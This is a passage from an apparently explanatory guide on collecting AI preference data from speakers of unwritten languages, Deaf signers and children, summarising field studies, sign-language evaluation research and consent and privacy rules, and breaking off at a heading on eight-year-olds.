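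Two researchers returned about three months later. With one of their hosts, they made a recording in Gormati that explained the project and asked for consent. In workshops, they compared the software to a small child who learns phrases by hearing them repeatedly. They also offered a voicemail box where farmers could keep a spoken diary, but nobody was interested, because people had no trouble remembering what they had done.

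The researchers showed people a photo of a crop or tool and asked them to talk through the steps of growing or using it, rather than asking for single words such as "cotton". Older people spoke at length, while younger ones were much briefer. The team then trained four younger members of the community to collect more recordings with a phone app containing 30 photos, and to help older people take part. Each of the four received 4,000 rupees, about $50. One was a young woman, and the team lent her a phone so that the collection would include women's voices.

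The team had hoped for 30 hours of speech but received 3 hours and 43 minutes. Contributors found it hard to see how describing photos would lead to anything useful. The recordings were also uneven, with 37 minutes about millet and 18 seconds about dried lentils, because people went through the same photos in the same order and did not always finish. Shuffling the items for each person would help avoid the same imbalance when collecting preferences.

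With so little data, the team divided the search tool into two parts, neither of which needed transcripts of Gormati. The first, a program trained on English and five other European languages, turned Gormati speech into a rough sequence of sounds. The second learned which sequences tended to go with which photo.

On the third visit, eight people who had not contributed recordings tested the tool. They described photos they were shown, and the researchers noted where each photo ranked in the tool's results. Visitors and animals interrupted some attempts. For 73 of the 99 usable descriptions, the right photo was among the first five results. The researchers had mostly left out photos with little recorded speech, so the tool would probably have done worse on the full set.

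Every recording was paired with a photo, so people could check the results by looking, without any writing. For a closer check, one member of the community listened to 40 randomly chosen descriptions and translated them aloud into Hindi, which the researchers wrote down and translated into English. The translations helped explain the failures. For instance, the description of replanting the onion field probably resembled what other people had said about planting millet. This closer check is weak, though, because nobody else confirmed the translations.

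After the trial, the team moved the collection to WhatsApp, which people already used. Someone posts a video of cooking or farming to a group, and the others reply with voice messages. The community has since added ten videos and 48 minutes of speech. Younger people found it easier to speak after hearing the original narration, because they could repeat part of it and then add their own knowledge. Hearing others first works well for collecting descriptions, but when collecting preferences, people may repeat each other's opinions unless the replies stay private until everyone has answered.

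### Finding a recording without a transcript

Booshanam, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Spoken Document Retrieval for an Unwritten Language*, later used the Gormati recordings to test a search method that needs no training on the language. An existing model, trained on speech in 147 languages, first turns each fiftieth of a second of sound into a list of numbers. Three smaller models, each trained on two hours of Tamil, Telugu or Gujarati, then combine these lists into one for each longer stretch of speech, so that stretches that sound alike get similar lists. To compare a spoken query with a recording, the system finds the closest match in the recording for each stretch of the query and averages the similarities.

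The researchers used 99 of the recordings as queries and searched a collection of 288. In 87.9% of searches, at least one of the top five results was another recording about the same photo. This is higher than the 74% from the village trial, but the tests were different. The earlier tool was tested with eight new people, while the later one was tested with recordings from the original collection, so the same person may have made both the query and a matching recording. However, the later test was made harder by including photos with only two recordings. The researchers have not yet tried the new method with Banjara users.

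A collector with hundreds of spoken comments could use such a tool to find some that mention a pest or a clinic, but it would be less reliable for counting them. Booshanam and colleagues' system scored 0.336 out of 1 on a stricter measure, which rewards a system for ranking every relevant recording above the irrelevant ones. The tool also searches largely by sound, so it might put "I liked the advice about the clinic" next to "I did not like the advice about the clinic". Someone who speaks the language still has to listen to find out what the person thought.

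### Keeping, transcribing or translating speech

Storing the audio preserves everything the person said, including the tone, and doesn't require anyone to agree on spelling. But only people who speak the language can use it, and listening takes time. A hundred 30-second comments come to 50 minutes of audio, which one speaker can get through in a morning with pauses for notes, but ten thousand would take more than 80 hours to hear once.

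Transcribing spoken comments in a borrowed script makes them quicker to search and compare. But Gormati speakers borrow different scripts in different states, so the same sentence could appear in Devanagari in one batch and Telugu letters in another. Without a standard spelling, two transcribers may spell the same word differently even within one village. Few speakers could check the transcripts, least of all older people, whose views are already the hardest to collect.

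Software that transcribes sounds instead of words does not solve this yet. When Booshanam and colleagues tested the earlier project's sound recogniser on Tamil, its transcriptions of the same word from different recordings differed in 54% of the sounds.

A collector can also transcribe a small part of the audio and let software look for the same words in the rest. *Spoken Term Detection Methods for Sparse Transcription* (2021) describes experiments on two oral languages with a few minutes of transcribed speech in each. Training a general sound recogniser on those few minutes gave better overall results than an older method that compares the sound directly. In contrast, one of Booshanam and colleagues' models got worse after about 30 minutes of extra training on Gormati with labels from software. The methods differ in other ways, but a few minutes of careful human transcription may be more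 useful than a much larger amount of machine transcription.

Translating comments into a dominant language such as Hindi lets a development team use them. If the translation is spoken, as in the Gormati project, the translator does not need to write. But a translator may turn a blunt complaint into a polite one, or choose between two meanings that the speaker left open. A second person who speaks both languages can listen to the original and the translation and point out any differences.

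If button presses already record the choices, a good default is to keep the original audio for as long as the speaker has agreed to and translate aloud a random sample of the comments. The collector can then translate more if the sample contains something unexpected. If the comments are only meant to help explain the choices, most may never need a transcript.

### When no model speaks the language

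Many unwritten languages have no chatbot whose answers a collector could play to raters. Scharenborg, Besacier and colleagues (2020) explain in *Speech Technology for Unwritten Languages* that developers cannot build speech technology for these languages in the standard way, because it relies on converting speech to text and text to speech.

Raters can still compare answers they cannot read if someone records them aloud. For the health-advice service in central India, a model could write two answers in Hindi, and a bilingual speaker could record them in Gondi. A second bilingual speaker, who has not seen the Hindi text, would then listen to the recordings and translate them back into Hindi. If the meaning differs from the original, the collector would have that answer recorded again.

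When raters hear a model's Hindi answers through a translator speaking Gondi, their preferences apply to what an answer contains, such as which advice comes first or whether it asks a question. These preferences don't measure how well a model speaks Gondi, because the raters hear only the translator's Gondi. The translator can also hide differences between the answers, for example by making a cold one sound friendly. The developer can use the preferences to train the model that wrote the Hindi answers, but should label them as judgments of translated speech. If a model later learns to speak Gondi, raters should repeat some of the comparisons with its own output.

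Translating, recording and checking the answers is manageable for a small dataset. If each answer takes ten minutes, 200 pairs, or 400 answers, will take about 67 hours. Playing Hindi answers to Gondi speakers who know Hindi would take less work, but it would exclude those who do not. In the Banjara settlement, the people who were not fluent in the dominant languages were mostly older, and the same may be true elsewhere.

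### A health question as a spoken comparison

Suppose a mother asks the service whether she should stop breastfeeding because her baby has diarrhoea. The collector wants Gondi speakers who read little to compare two answers that raters have so far judged in written Hindi.

First, a clinician checks both answers. If one is unsafe, the collector removes it, because a vote should not decide which treatment is correct. Next, the collector decides what the comparison should reveal. The organisations that advised the Samiksha project wanted chatbots to ask for missing details before giving advice, so the two answers here differ mainly in that respect. The collector rewrites them in short sentences for listening:

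- **Pot:** "Keep breastfeeding. After each loose stool, give small sips of oral rehydration solution. Go to the clinic today if you see blood in the stool or the baby will not drink."
- **Tree:** "Keep breastfeeding. How old is the baby, and have you seen any blood in the stool? Tell me, and I will say what to give and whether to go to the clinic today."

The answers are 31 and 33 words long in English, so length is unlikely to decide the choice. One Gondi speaker records both answers and another records the mother's question. The collector then replaces each part of the written task:

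| Part of the task | Written version | Spoken version |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A page of guidelines | A helper's explanation and two practice questions |
| Mother's question | Text on a screen | A recording in Gondi |
| Answers | Two long texts | Two recordings of about 15 seconds, each with its own picture |
| Criteria | Five qualities scored from 1 to 5 | "If your sister asked this, which answer should she hear?" |
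| Choice | A six-step scale | Two buttons, with the option to replay or say "I can't choose" |
| Reason | Typed sentences | An optional spoken comment |

One practice question pairs a sensible answer with one about something unrelated, such as bus times. If the rater picks the wrong one, the helper checks the sound and explains the buttons again before assuming that the rater isn't paying attention. Half the raters hear the answer marked with a pot first, and half hear the one marked with a tree first. On a basic phone without pictures, raters press 1 for the first answer they heard or 2 for the second. They are told to wait for the beep.

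The helper wears no headphones and sits where they can't see the buttons, so the rater can choose in private but still ask for help. After the choice, a recorded voice asks what made that answer better. A rater might say that the clinic is two hours away, so the mother needs to know what to do before she sets out. That comment could explain why the rater preferred the answer paired with the pot, which the button press alone would not show.

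The stored record contains the question, the two answers and the choice, as in a written comparison. The collector also notes the order of the answers, who recorded them and whether the rater asked for a replay. To find out whether the new format changes people's choices, the collector can recruit people who speak Gondi and read Hindi well, then randomly assign half to hear short answers in Gondi and half to read the same answers in Hindi. If the two groups often disagree, the difference could come from the language or from listening, so a third group should hear the answers in Hindi.

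## Collecting preferences from signers by video

A recorded voice can replace text for a Gondi speaker, but a signer needs the instructions, the question and both answers as signed video, along with a way to reply without writing or speaking. Much of the method comes from years of studies in which Deaf people have rated computer-generated signing. Those studies mostly test how good the signing is, but someone collecting preferences also wants to know which advice signers prefer.

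### Why captions do not solve the problem

Captions turn speech into text in the same language, so they help deaf people who read that language well. For many signers, it is a second language with a different grammar. *Beyond Technical Metrics* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the differences in Chinese Natural Sign Language, which grew out of Deaf people's daily lives. Its signers put question words at the end of a clause. They mark negatives with the face or head while signing, and they use handshapes that stand for objects to show where things are and how they move.

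Written words come one after another, so they can't easily reproduce what a signer expresses all at once. An article in Sixth Tone, an online magazine based in Shanghai, cites a researcher's estimate that half the signs in Chinese Sign Language have no matching Chinese word. The writer's team also tested the main Chinese signing avatars, animated figures that sign. The avatars did well when signed and spoken Chinese use a similar word order, but struggled with simple sentences about space or simultaneous events, such as "fish are swimming in water".

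Linguists can write signing down as gloss, using one spoken-language word per sign, but a plain list of words leaves out facial expressions and the use of space. In *Evaluating American Sign Language Generation Through the Participation of Native ASL Signers*, Huenerfauth, Zhao and colleagues (2007) point out that American Sign Language (ASL) has no standard written form, and that its users would watch an animation, not read written ASL. They also report that most deaf 18-year-olds read less well than a typical hearing 10-year-old. That figure is almost twenty years old, but if it is still roughly right, many signers would find it too hard to read two long written answers, even before having to write anything.

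### What typing and speaking cost a signer

In *We do use it, but not how hearing people think*, Huffman, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 80 Deaf and hard-of-hearing adults in the United States about text chatbots and interviewed 11. Of the 68 survey respondents who had used one, 30 had trouble writing effective prompts and seven found the answers hard to understand. One native ASL user wrote that "it takes time to generate the right prompt because it's text-only".

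This can waste the signer's time and distort preference data. If a signer's English prompt doesn't convey what they meant, both answers may miss the point, and the signer can only pick the better guess. One respondent used ChatGPT to correct the English of a question before giving it to Gemini. A rater who did the same with written reasons could be dropped from a project, since Meta's Community Alignment project removed some people it suspected of using AI to write their explanations.

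Many signers still find chatbots useful. The share of users who felt anxious daily or weekly about writing to hearing people fell from 15% without a chatbot to 6% with one. Some signers will therefore be happy to compare answers in English, so a collector should offer both English and sign language and record which one each rater chose.

The survey also suggests that signers might prefer direct answers that hearing raters find rude. Respondents described Deaf culture as more blunt than hearing culture, and one disliked phrases such as "I hope this email finds you well". The survey did not test this preference, but a collector could do so by showing both groups a direct answer and a softened one with the same content.

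Speech is not a reliable substitute for typing. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants*, DeVries, Okosi and colleagues (2026) asked 20 deaf and hard-of-hearing people to give Amazon's Alexa ten set commands. Alexa made no errors with half the participants, recognized nothing that two others said, and had word error rates from under 1% to 31% with the remaining eight.

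The researchers recruited people who use spoken English or were interested in speaking to voice assistants, so signers in general would probably do worse. Commands such as "set a timer" are also much easier to recognise than an opinion about medical advice. Even people whom Alexa understood did not always want to speak. One participant did not want other people to start depending on his or her voice.

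Participants also tried a touchscreen with commands suggested by a language model, and a version in which a hidden researcher repeated their words to Alexa more clearly. The three methods scored between 60 and 64 on a usability scale from 0 to 100, with no significant differences. In an earlier test that DeVries and colleagues describe, 23 deaf participants rated signed commands 72 and Alexa's own touchscreen feature 61. A person secretly operated the device when participants signed. The two tests involved different people, but the higher score for signing is a good reason to let signers reply in sign.

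### Instructions in sign and Deaf staff

The instructions should be in the language the raters use with each other, rather than a word-for-word signing of the written guidelines. When Huenerfauth and colleagues tested animations with 15 native signers, the signers rated ASL sentences significantly higher for grammar, naturalness and ease of understanding than sentences in Signed English, which signs English word for word.

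Huenerfauth and colleagues recommend having a native signer on the research team, giving instructions in ASL, and chatting with participants in ASL before the study begins. They warn that skipping these steps can affect the results. For example, someone who meets a hearing researcher may switch to signing that follows English word order and judge the clips by that standard. The European Union of the Deaf found in its own projects that the Deaf staff who do this work need time and pay for it.

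ASL has no standard sign for "generative AI" or "large language model". Huffman and colleagues found that people use signs that translate roughly as "message AI" or "type AI". For their survey, the researchers chose the term "Text AI" and defined it at the start. A collector should agree on signs for technical terms with local signers before filming, because changing a sign afterwards means filming again.

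A good way to make the video is to have a Deaf signer work from the meaning of the instructions, not their written order. A second signer who has not seen the written version then watches the video and explains the task. If the explanation leaves out the option to say "I can't choose", the first signer films that part again. The worldwide survey by Atwell and colleagues had written questions, so this kind of check was not possible.

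Questionnaires need even more care, because a small mistranslation can change the score. The usability scale in the Alexa study has five positive statements and five negative ones, such as "I found the system very cumbersome to use". Each statement is worth up to ten points. A satisfied user who misreads a negative statement as positive and strongly agrees with it loses all ten points, which is more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest of the study's three average scores.

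DeVries and colleagues let participants choose between the English questionnaire and an ASL translation that other researchers had validated. Validation means testing the translated questions on signers to check that they measure the same thing as the originals. A signed health questionnaire would need the same validation before a clinic compared signers' scores with those of hearing patients. For a single question about which answer is better, a check by a second signer and a small pilot are probably enough.

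### Showing two signed answers

Suppose the health-advice service in central India wants to know which of two answers Deaf parents prefer when a baby has diarrhoea. One Deaf signer should record both answers in Indian Sign Language, with the same clothes, background and pace. If an avatar signed them, raters would be judging the avatar as well as the advice. *Towards AI-driven Sign Language Generation with Non-manual Markers* (Zhang, Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues, 2025) reports that current systems often translate grammar badly and leave out facial cues and body language. The service should include avatars in the comparison only if it aims to improve them.

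The rater watches the signed question, then each answer in full, one after the other, because nobody can follow two signed videos at once. Half the raters see one answer first and half see the other, because listeners in the experiment on spoken answers favoured the one they heard last, and signers may do the same. After the first viewing, raters can replay either answer. The button for each answer can show a still from its video, so raters don't have to remember which was "A". Raters on a video call can choose by signing "first" or "second".

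When a computer generates the signing, the task needs separate questions about meaning and movement, because smooth signing can make no sense and jerky signing can give the right answer. In *BackTranslation2.0* (Cory, Ivashechkin and colleagues, 2026), raters scored British Sign Language on grammar, the accuracy of the signs' form, fluency of movement, and faithfulness to the intended message, using a procedure that linguists and deaf experts developed together. Developers can use these scores to find what to repair, but an ordinary user needs to answer only the questions about meaning and movement.

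Including some real signing among the clips also helps. In *Neural Sign Actors* (2023), 15 people fluent in ASL rated from 1 to 10 how well videos matched a written sentence. Videos of real signers averaged 8.7, animations that copied the real signers' movements averaged 8.1, and signing generated from text averaged 5.8. Turning a person into an animated figure therefore lowered the score by 0.6 points, and generating the movements from text lowered it by another 2.3. Without the real videos, a developer might have compared the 5.8 with a perfect 10 and attributed the whole gap to the system.

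An avatar's appearance can affect ratings too. *Continuous 3D Multi-Channel Sign Language Production* (2021) showed moving skeletons to 20 Deaf participants so that a finished character's appearance would not influence their judgment of the signing. The participants compared generated movements with real ones, and separately translated what they saw to show whether they had understood it.

### Twelve signers and a thousand questions

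The largest of these rating studies comes closest to ordinary chatbot feedback. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SignGPT*, built a system that answers a signed question with a signed reply. It works in three steps:

1. SignGPT translates the signed question into English.
2. A small language model from Meta writes a one-sentence reply in English.
3. SignGPT turns the reply into movements for an animated signer.

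The researchers compared it with MotionGPT, an earlier system for general human movement that they had retrained on signing. Both systems answered 1,000 questions from a collection of ASL videos. Twelve Deaf ASL users, aged 20 to 30, rated the replies at home over a month. Three of them judged each pair of replies, so each person rated 250 pairs. The two replies appeared in random order, without the systems' names.

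| Average rating from 1 to 5 | SignGPT | MotionGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness: does the reply answer the question? | 3.67 | 2.71 |
| Smoothness: does the signing move without jerks? | 4.35 | 1.26 |

The gap in smoothness is about three times the gap in appropriateness. If the raters had only chosen the better reply, most would probably have rejected the jerky one whatever it meant, and a reward model trained on those choices would have learned mostly about movement. The separate questions help, but they cannot fully isolate appropriateness from smoothness. Li and colleagues told raters to ignore visual faults when judging meaning, but very jerky signing is also harder to understand.

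The raters saw a written translation alongside each signed question. This helped them check whether the reply fitted, but the study therefore did not show whether people who read little could do the task. It also had no human replies for comparison, so it is hard to say how far 3.67 falls short of what a person's reply would have scored. The researchers treat the study as exploratory.

They used the ratings only to evaluate the two systems. A developer could turn the appropriateness scores into training pairs by marking the higher-scoring reply to each question as preferred. However, a bad reply might result from an error in any of the three steps. In one example, a signer asked which colours would look good with something. MotionGPT translated this as "See, it doesn't take much paint at all", and the language model wrote a sensible response to the wrong sentence. Marking that response as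 rejected would penalise the language model for a translation error. A collector should therefore save the English text from each step and have someone who knows both languages find the mistake before anyone uses the pair for training.

### Checking whether raters understood the signing

A signer can also be confident about a clip they have misunderstood. Huenerfauth and colleagues asked signers how understandable the team's animations were, then tested their comprehension with a matching task. The two measures agreed only moderately.

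Liu and colleagues worked with four Deaf co-researchers over five workshops to develop a framework with seven dimensions for judging signing. They then tested it with 24 native signers of Chinese Natural Sign Language, who watched human and AI-generated signing of statements, questions and negative sentences.

| Dimension | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | How well people think they understood, and whether they can paraphrase the clip | 37.6% correct paraphrases for human signing, 24.5% for AI |
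| Temporal fluency | Timing and flow | Human signing 0.86 points higher |
| Spatial grammar | Use of space to show positions and relationships | Human signing 0.82 points higher |
| Non-manual markers | Grammar on the face and head | Human signing 0.53 points higher |
| Expressiveness | Feeling and emphasis | Human signing 0.44 points higher |
| Mental demand | Effort needed to follow | AI signing 9.54 points more demanding |
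| Acceptance | Willingness to use such signing | Human signing 9.91 points higher |

The system had scored much better on a technical measure, correctly choosing 80.6% of the symbols for handshapes and movements. Signers also gave its clips higher comprehension ratings than their paraphrases justified, which the co-researchers called "pseudo-understanding". Questions and negative sentences caused the most trouble because the system often failed to coordinate the face with the hands.

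Poor comprehension of AI-generated signing is a serious problem for preference data. If a rater has an independent 24.5% chance of understanding each of two AI-generated clips, they will understand both only 6% of the time. The figure could be much higher for a chatbot's answers, because the clips tested were single sentences and even human signing was paraphrased correctly only 37.6% of the time. Still, if a rater misunderstood one of the clips, their preference is weak evidence of which gave better advice.

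To check the videos, the collector can ask raters to sign back the main point of each answer in a random tenth of comparisons. If many raters get it wrong, the collector should fix the videos before collecting more choices. Asking about all seven dimensions every time would make the session far too long, so the full framework is more useful for testing a signing system before collecting preferences.

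Raters' views also depended on where the signing would be used. Of the 24 participants, 18 accepted AI signing for announcements in shopping centres or on public transport, but rejected it for medical instructions and personal conversations. The participants were recruited online and were mostly young, so older signers might be less accepting. A health service that asks patients only which of two avatars is better won't find out if they want neither, so it should also ask whether they would use the one they prefer. *Cripping AI* recommends testing sign language systems in real situations, such as watching the news or attending a lecture, where such objections are likely to come up.

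### Signed replies and their translation

If the collector wants a reason as well as a choice, the rater can sign it to a camera or to a Deaf staff member on a video call. Huffman and colleagues let people answer open questions in English or by uploading a video in ASL. Some people had difficulty uploading, and a Deaf researcher held a video call with one person who asked for it. Letting raters record, preview and re-record their answers inside the rating page would avoid some of this difficulty.

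Someone then has to translate the reply if the developers do not sign. AI models are not yet good enough to do this alone. *CNSL-bench* (2026) tested how well 21 models that handle images or video as well as text understand Chinese signing, and as a group they performed well below humans. Translation errors can reverse the meaning of a comment. If a rater signs "understand second answer" while shaking their head to mean that they did not understand it, a translation based only on the hands would report that they did.

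In Huffman and colleagues' study, a Deaf researcher translated the signed interviews into English. DeVries and colleagues had a researcher speak an English translation over the recordings, and team members fluent in both languages checked the transcripts. Including this check is safer, as it is for spoken comments. Deaf translators are a good first choice because they are more likely to recognise a regional sign or a joke. The collector should tell translators to mark uncertain passages instead of guessing, then ask the rater what they meant while the session is still fresh.

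A single English sentence may also be the wrong target for translating a signed comment. In *Reimagining Sign Language Technologies*, Tang and Piper (2026) studied how Chinese Deaf content creators translate for their audiences. They use the idea of translanguaging, in which people draw on several languages and forms of expression together. For example, a rater might sign a comment, spell out a medicine's name and point to part of the video. The translator can record this as a short English summary, with notes on what the rater pointed at and what their facial expressions added. If the summary is ambiguous, the developers should ask the translator before using it to change a label.

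### Faces that cannot be hidden

Blurring a face protects most people who appear in a video, but in signing it also removes grammar, because raised eyebrows or a shaken head can change what a sentence means. Hiding other parts of the body causes problems too. A11y Paradise's *Sign Language and Technology*, a review on a website about accessibility, describes a test of disguised signing videos. The version that hid the signer's torso protected identity best, with 88% of viewers agreeing that it disguised the person. But viewers missed the body language, and one said that it "doesn't feel like real signing".

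To hide a signer's appearance, a collector could replace them with an avatar that copies their movements, or keep only the positions of points on their body. Both methods can lose small facial movements, and friends may still recognise the signer by their signing style or the story they tell.

Not recording raters is the safest option, so for most comparisons a collector can store the button press and ask for a signed reason only in a small sample. A rater who does not want to be recorded could explain the reason in a live call, while a Deaf staff member writes down an English translation and signs it back for approval. The notes are less complete than a recording, and nobody else can check the translation later, but a frank comment may be more useful than a cautious one in a recording.

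When a recording is necessary, only the translator and one checker need to see it before the collector deletes it and keeps the translation. If the developers later need to show the comment to other signers, and the original rater agrees, a Deaf actor can sign it again with any identifying details changed. A11y Paradise notes that some researchers built ASL datasets from internet videos taken without consent, so signers have good reason to be wary of letting their videos train a signing system.

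### Feedback by editing

A signer who can see exactly what is wrong with a clip may prefer to fix it. *Human-Centered Editable Speech-to-Sign-Language Generation* (Li, 2026) describes a system that turns speech into an animated signer and lets people edit six fields for each sign: its name, handshape, path, duration, facial and head movements, and emphasis. After a change, the system redraws about two seconds of movement around it and leaves the rest alone.

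Twenty Deaf or hard-of-hearing adults and five professional ASL interpreters tried the system with and without editing. They made an average of 1.7 edits per sentence, which took about eight seconds. The most common edits were to the hands (42%), duration (28%) and facial expression (19%). Participants' ratings of how well the animation conveyed its meaning rose from 3.2 to 4.1 out of 5 when they could edit. Some of this gain may come from participants' satisfaction at having fixed something themselves. A stronger test would be to show other signers the original and edited clips without saying which was which.

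Edits fit preference training well. The edited clip can be the preferred item and the original the rejected one, and the two differ only in the part that the signer changed. An edit also shows what was wrong, such as eyebrows that went up too late, whereas an ordinary comparison might show only that a rater disliked the clip. But signers can edit only what the interface allows. Body posture, shoulder movement and gaze were not fully available in the animations, so a small number of edits to these features would not mean that signers were happy with them. The sign names are also English words, which could put off someone who reads little.

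Li plans to use the edits for training in a slightly different way. The system stores the original, the edited version, the user's rating and an interpreter's rating, and every two weeks training adjusts the model towards signing with a high combined score:

Reward = (user weight × user rating) + (interpreter weight × interpreter rating)

If a developer averages a Deaf user's rating and an interpreter's rating with equal weight, a clip that the Deaf user rates 2 and the interpreter rates 5 gets 3.5, the same as a clip with the ratings reversed. Interpreters may have different standards, so a developer who wants the system to serve Deaf users would need to give Deaf users' ratings more weight.

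There is no evidence yet that this training works. The study compared editing with not editing, but did not compare the model before and after training on the edits. The paper's training log lists thousands of stored edits over 12 weeks, but according to a note, these numbers are estimates that real data will replace. The reported usability gain is 13 points in the abstract but about 8 in the results. The editing method is worth trying, but the paper is not a reliable guide to how much training would help or how many edits it would need.

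### Preference pairs that no signer chose

Some sign language systems already use preference training without asking signers for preferences. *SignDPO* (Pu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies direct preference optimization to a model that translates signing into text. The model takes as input the positions of 69 points on the signer's hands, face and upper body in each video frame.

The preferred item in each pair is the existing reference translation. Software produces the rejected side in one of two ways. For some pairs, the researchers damage the signing by playing it backwards, shuffling the frames, removing a hand or substituting another person's sentence. The text stays the same, and they train the model to assign that text a higher probability with the real signing than with the damaged version. For others, the signing stays the same and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano writes a plausible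 but inaccurate translation as the rejected item.

No signer chose between the items in any pair. The method improved translation on a test of Chinese Sign Language. Ordinary training produced a score of 21.8 out of 100 for matching the reference translations. Adding only the pairs with wrong text raised it to 25.1, and using both kinds of pairs raised it to 28.4. However, the researchers trained the model that wrote the wrong translations partly on material from the test sets, which could have indirectly helped the system.

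Automatically generated pairs teach a model to notice details of signing and match an accepted translation. They save signers' time, since nobody needs to ask them whether a sentence makes more sense forwards than backwards. But collectors cannot use them to learn whether signers would accept an accurate translation that makes a blunt remark sound rude. To find out, a collector could show Deaf people who read English well a signed clip with two accurate translations and ask which one they would want a hearing doctor to read.

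## Collecting preferences from children

Unlike signers, children are missing from the ratings mainly because the rules exclude them. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but many younger children have already used a chatbot. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit, surveyed a nationally representative group of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 36% of nine-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used one.

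Hardly any of these children could become raters. The youngest age band in *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with 530 PRISM participants, is 18 to 24. Respondent, a company that recruits research participants, has no members under 18, but Katzman explains in *Can Respondent Recruit People Under the Age of 18?* that it can reach children through their parents. *Recruit Online Participants with Children Helping Science*, an announcement from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a website where parents can find online studies. Both routes favour families with internet access and a parent who has time to look.

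### Permission from parents and children

Ethics boards usually require a parent's consent and the child's own agreement, called assent. US federal research rules define assent as a clear yes, so a child who merely doesn't object has not assented. Those rules apply mainly to government-funded research. A company testing its own product may fall outside them, but it should still ask the child.

Ethics review boards generally want parents to agree actively, for example by returning a signed form. This protects children, but it also excludes those whose parents don't return the form because they are busy or can't read it. An audit of who is missing should count unanswered forms separately from refusals.

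A collector might tell a seven-year-old, "You'll hear two answers and show me which you like. You can stop whenever you want." The collector can then ask the child what they will do if they want to stop. Some children will agree to take part because a parent or teacher has already said yes, so the collector should also offer a break if a child goes quiet or keeps looking at the door.

Privacy law adds conditions. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule covers commercial websites and apps that target children under 13 or know they are collecting a child's data. These services generally need a parent's verifiable consent before they collect the data, and a recording of a child's voice or face counts as personal data. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the rule, tightened it in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.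 The rule now also counts voiceprints and facial templates as personal data, bans keeping children's data indefinitely, and requires separate consent before a company discloses the data to others, unless the service needs the disclosure to work.

The commission said that disclosing children's data to train AI does not qualify for that exception. A parent who lets a child use a rating app has therefore not agreed to let the app's owner send the recordings to an AI developer. The rule allows an app to record a child's spoken request without prior consent, but only to answer that request, and the app must then delete the audio immediately instead of keeping it for training.

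The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets children consent to an online service's use of their data from age 16. Countries may lower this to 13, as Belgium and Sweden have done. A recording of a child is personal data whatever the child's age, and a collector who obtained it for one purpose can't reuse it for an incompatible one. The law does not ban training on children's recordings, but the collector needs a legal basis and must explain the training in words the child can understand. A 14-year-old who can legally accept an app's terms may still need a parent's permission to join a study.

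Storing only the child's choice reduces most of these problems, as it does for signers and speakers of unwritten languages. If a recording is necessary, the parent and child should be able to refuse its use for training and still take part.

### What children can judge at different ages

To answer a question well, a child has to understand the words, recall the experience, realise that the question asks for a judgment, and have a way to express that judgment. *Five Degrees of Happiness* (Hall, Hume and Tazzyman) uses these four steps to explain why surveys of children go wrong. An ordinary preference comparison could fail at any of these steps.

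The table is a rough guide. Most of the evidence behind it comes from games and toys, and children of the same age differ a great deal.

| Age | Choosing between two | Scale of faces | Explaining a choice | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | Possible with short items and pictures | Unreliable | A few words, or showing | Only about very familiar things |
| 6–8 | Suitable | Shows large differences, with many top scores | Talking or drawing | With a story or object to check against |
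| 9–11 | Suitable | Better, but still mostly positive | Can suggest their own criteria | Can look for errors, but may miss fluent ones |
| 12–15 | Suitable for short written or spoken answers | Ordinary five-point scales usually work | A spoken or typed sentence | Needs an expert check on specialist topics |

Accuracy is the hardest of these judgments because a chatbot can sound right when it is wrong. A collector can make accuracy easier to judge by choosing a subject the children know. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes a workshop in which young children read *The Very Hungry Caterpillar* and then questioned an AI toy about it. They checked the toy's answers against the book, repeated questions and noticed how confident it sounded. Children can check answers about a story this way, but not medical advice.

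### Faces and stickers

Researchers often ask children to rate things with the Smileyometer, a row of five faces running from "Awful" to "Brilliant". The middle face has a slight smile because children read a straight mouth as bored or annoyed. *Using the Smileyometer to measure UX with children* (Read and Horton, 2025) reviews more than 20 years of its use in measuring user experience (UX), or what a product is like to use.

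Younger children often give top scores. In the first studies, which involved 116 children aged 6 to 10, around 60% gave top scores both before and after trying something. In a later study, 47 children aged 7 to 9 and 26 aged 12 or 13 rated several online games. More than 40% of the younger group gave every game the same score, compared with fewer than 10% of the older group.

Young children can still use the scale to show large differences. In another study, 24 six- and seven-year-olds gave three products average scores of 4.8, 3.5 and 3.6, in line with what adult evaluators had predicted. Chatbot answers usually differ much less than these products did, so children's scores may not show which of two decent explanations they prefer.

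Top scores could mean that children liked everything, wanted to please the adult, or had already given an earlier item the highest score and couldn't go higher. Hall and colleagues found evidence of the last problem in a pilot with 12 children, which tested two versions of a game for 9- to 11-year-olds. Children talked to a character using pictures in one version and text menus in the other. Most gave high marks to whichever version they tried first, and then couldn't score the second any higher even if they preferred it.

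In the main test, 71 children rated both versions on eight questions, with half trying each version first. The scores were similar, and no child used either of the two unhappy faces. The researchers then gave each child a gold star to stick on a picture of their favourite version. Of the 60 stickers in the results, 55 went to the picture version. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a score difference of ln(55/5), or about 2.4, a very strong preference that did not show up in the face ratings.

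Hall and colleagues later removed the neutral and unhappy faces, leaving five that ran from slightly to extremely happy. In a test, 29 children used the whole scale between them. The scale is useful for comparing things children mostly enjoy, but a child who hated an answer would have no face to choose. A wider spread of scores also doesn't prove that the scores are more accurate.

Children give high scores in recent AI studies too. In *Tinker Tales* (2026), all six children who answered rated making stories with an AI system 4 or 5 out of 5. By contrast, only 15% of the 9- to 12-year-old AI users in the Common Sense Media survey said they enjoyed it "a lot". The questions and products were different, so the comparison doesn't show that the six children exaggerated. Still, high ratings alone don't show that children love a chatbot.

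The "This or That" method asks preschoolers to compare two products directly. According to Read and Horton, Zaman and colleagues found in 2013 that it worked better than the Smileyometer for this age group. However, the two games in that study were very similar, so the children's similar Smileyometer scores may have been correct. A forced choice can produce a winner even when children barely prefer one product to the other. Repeating some pairs with the sides swapped, as with picture cards for adults, would show how many children choose the same item again.

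Hall and colleagues warn that a child's choice reveals little because it doesn't show why the child liked something. That matters to a designer who needs to know what to fix, but stickers are still more useful than faces for preference training.

### A comparison for eight-year-olds

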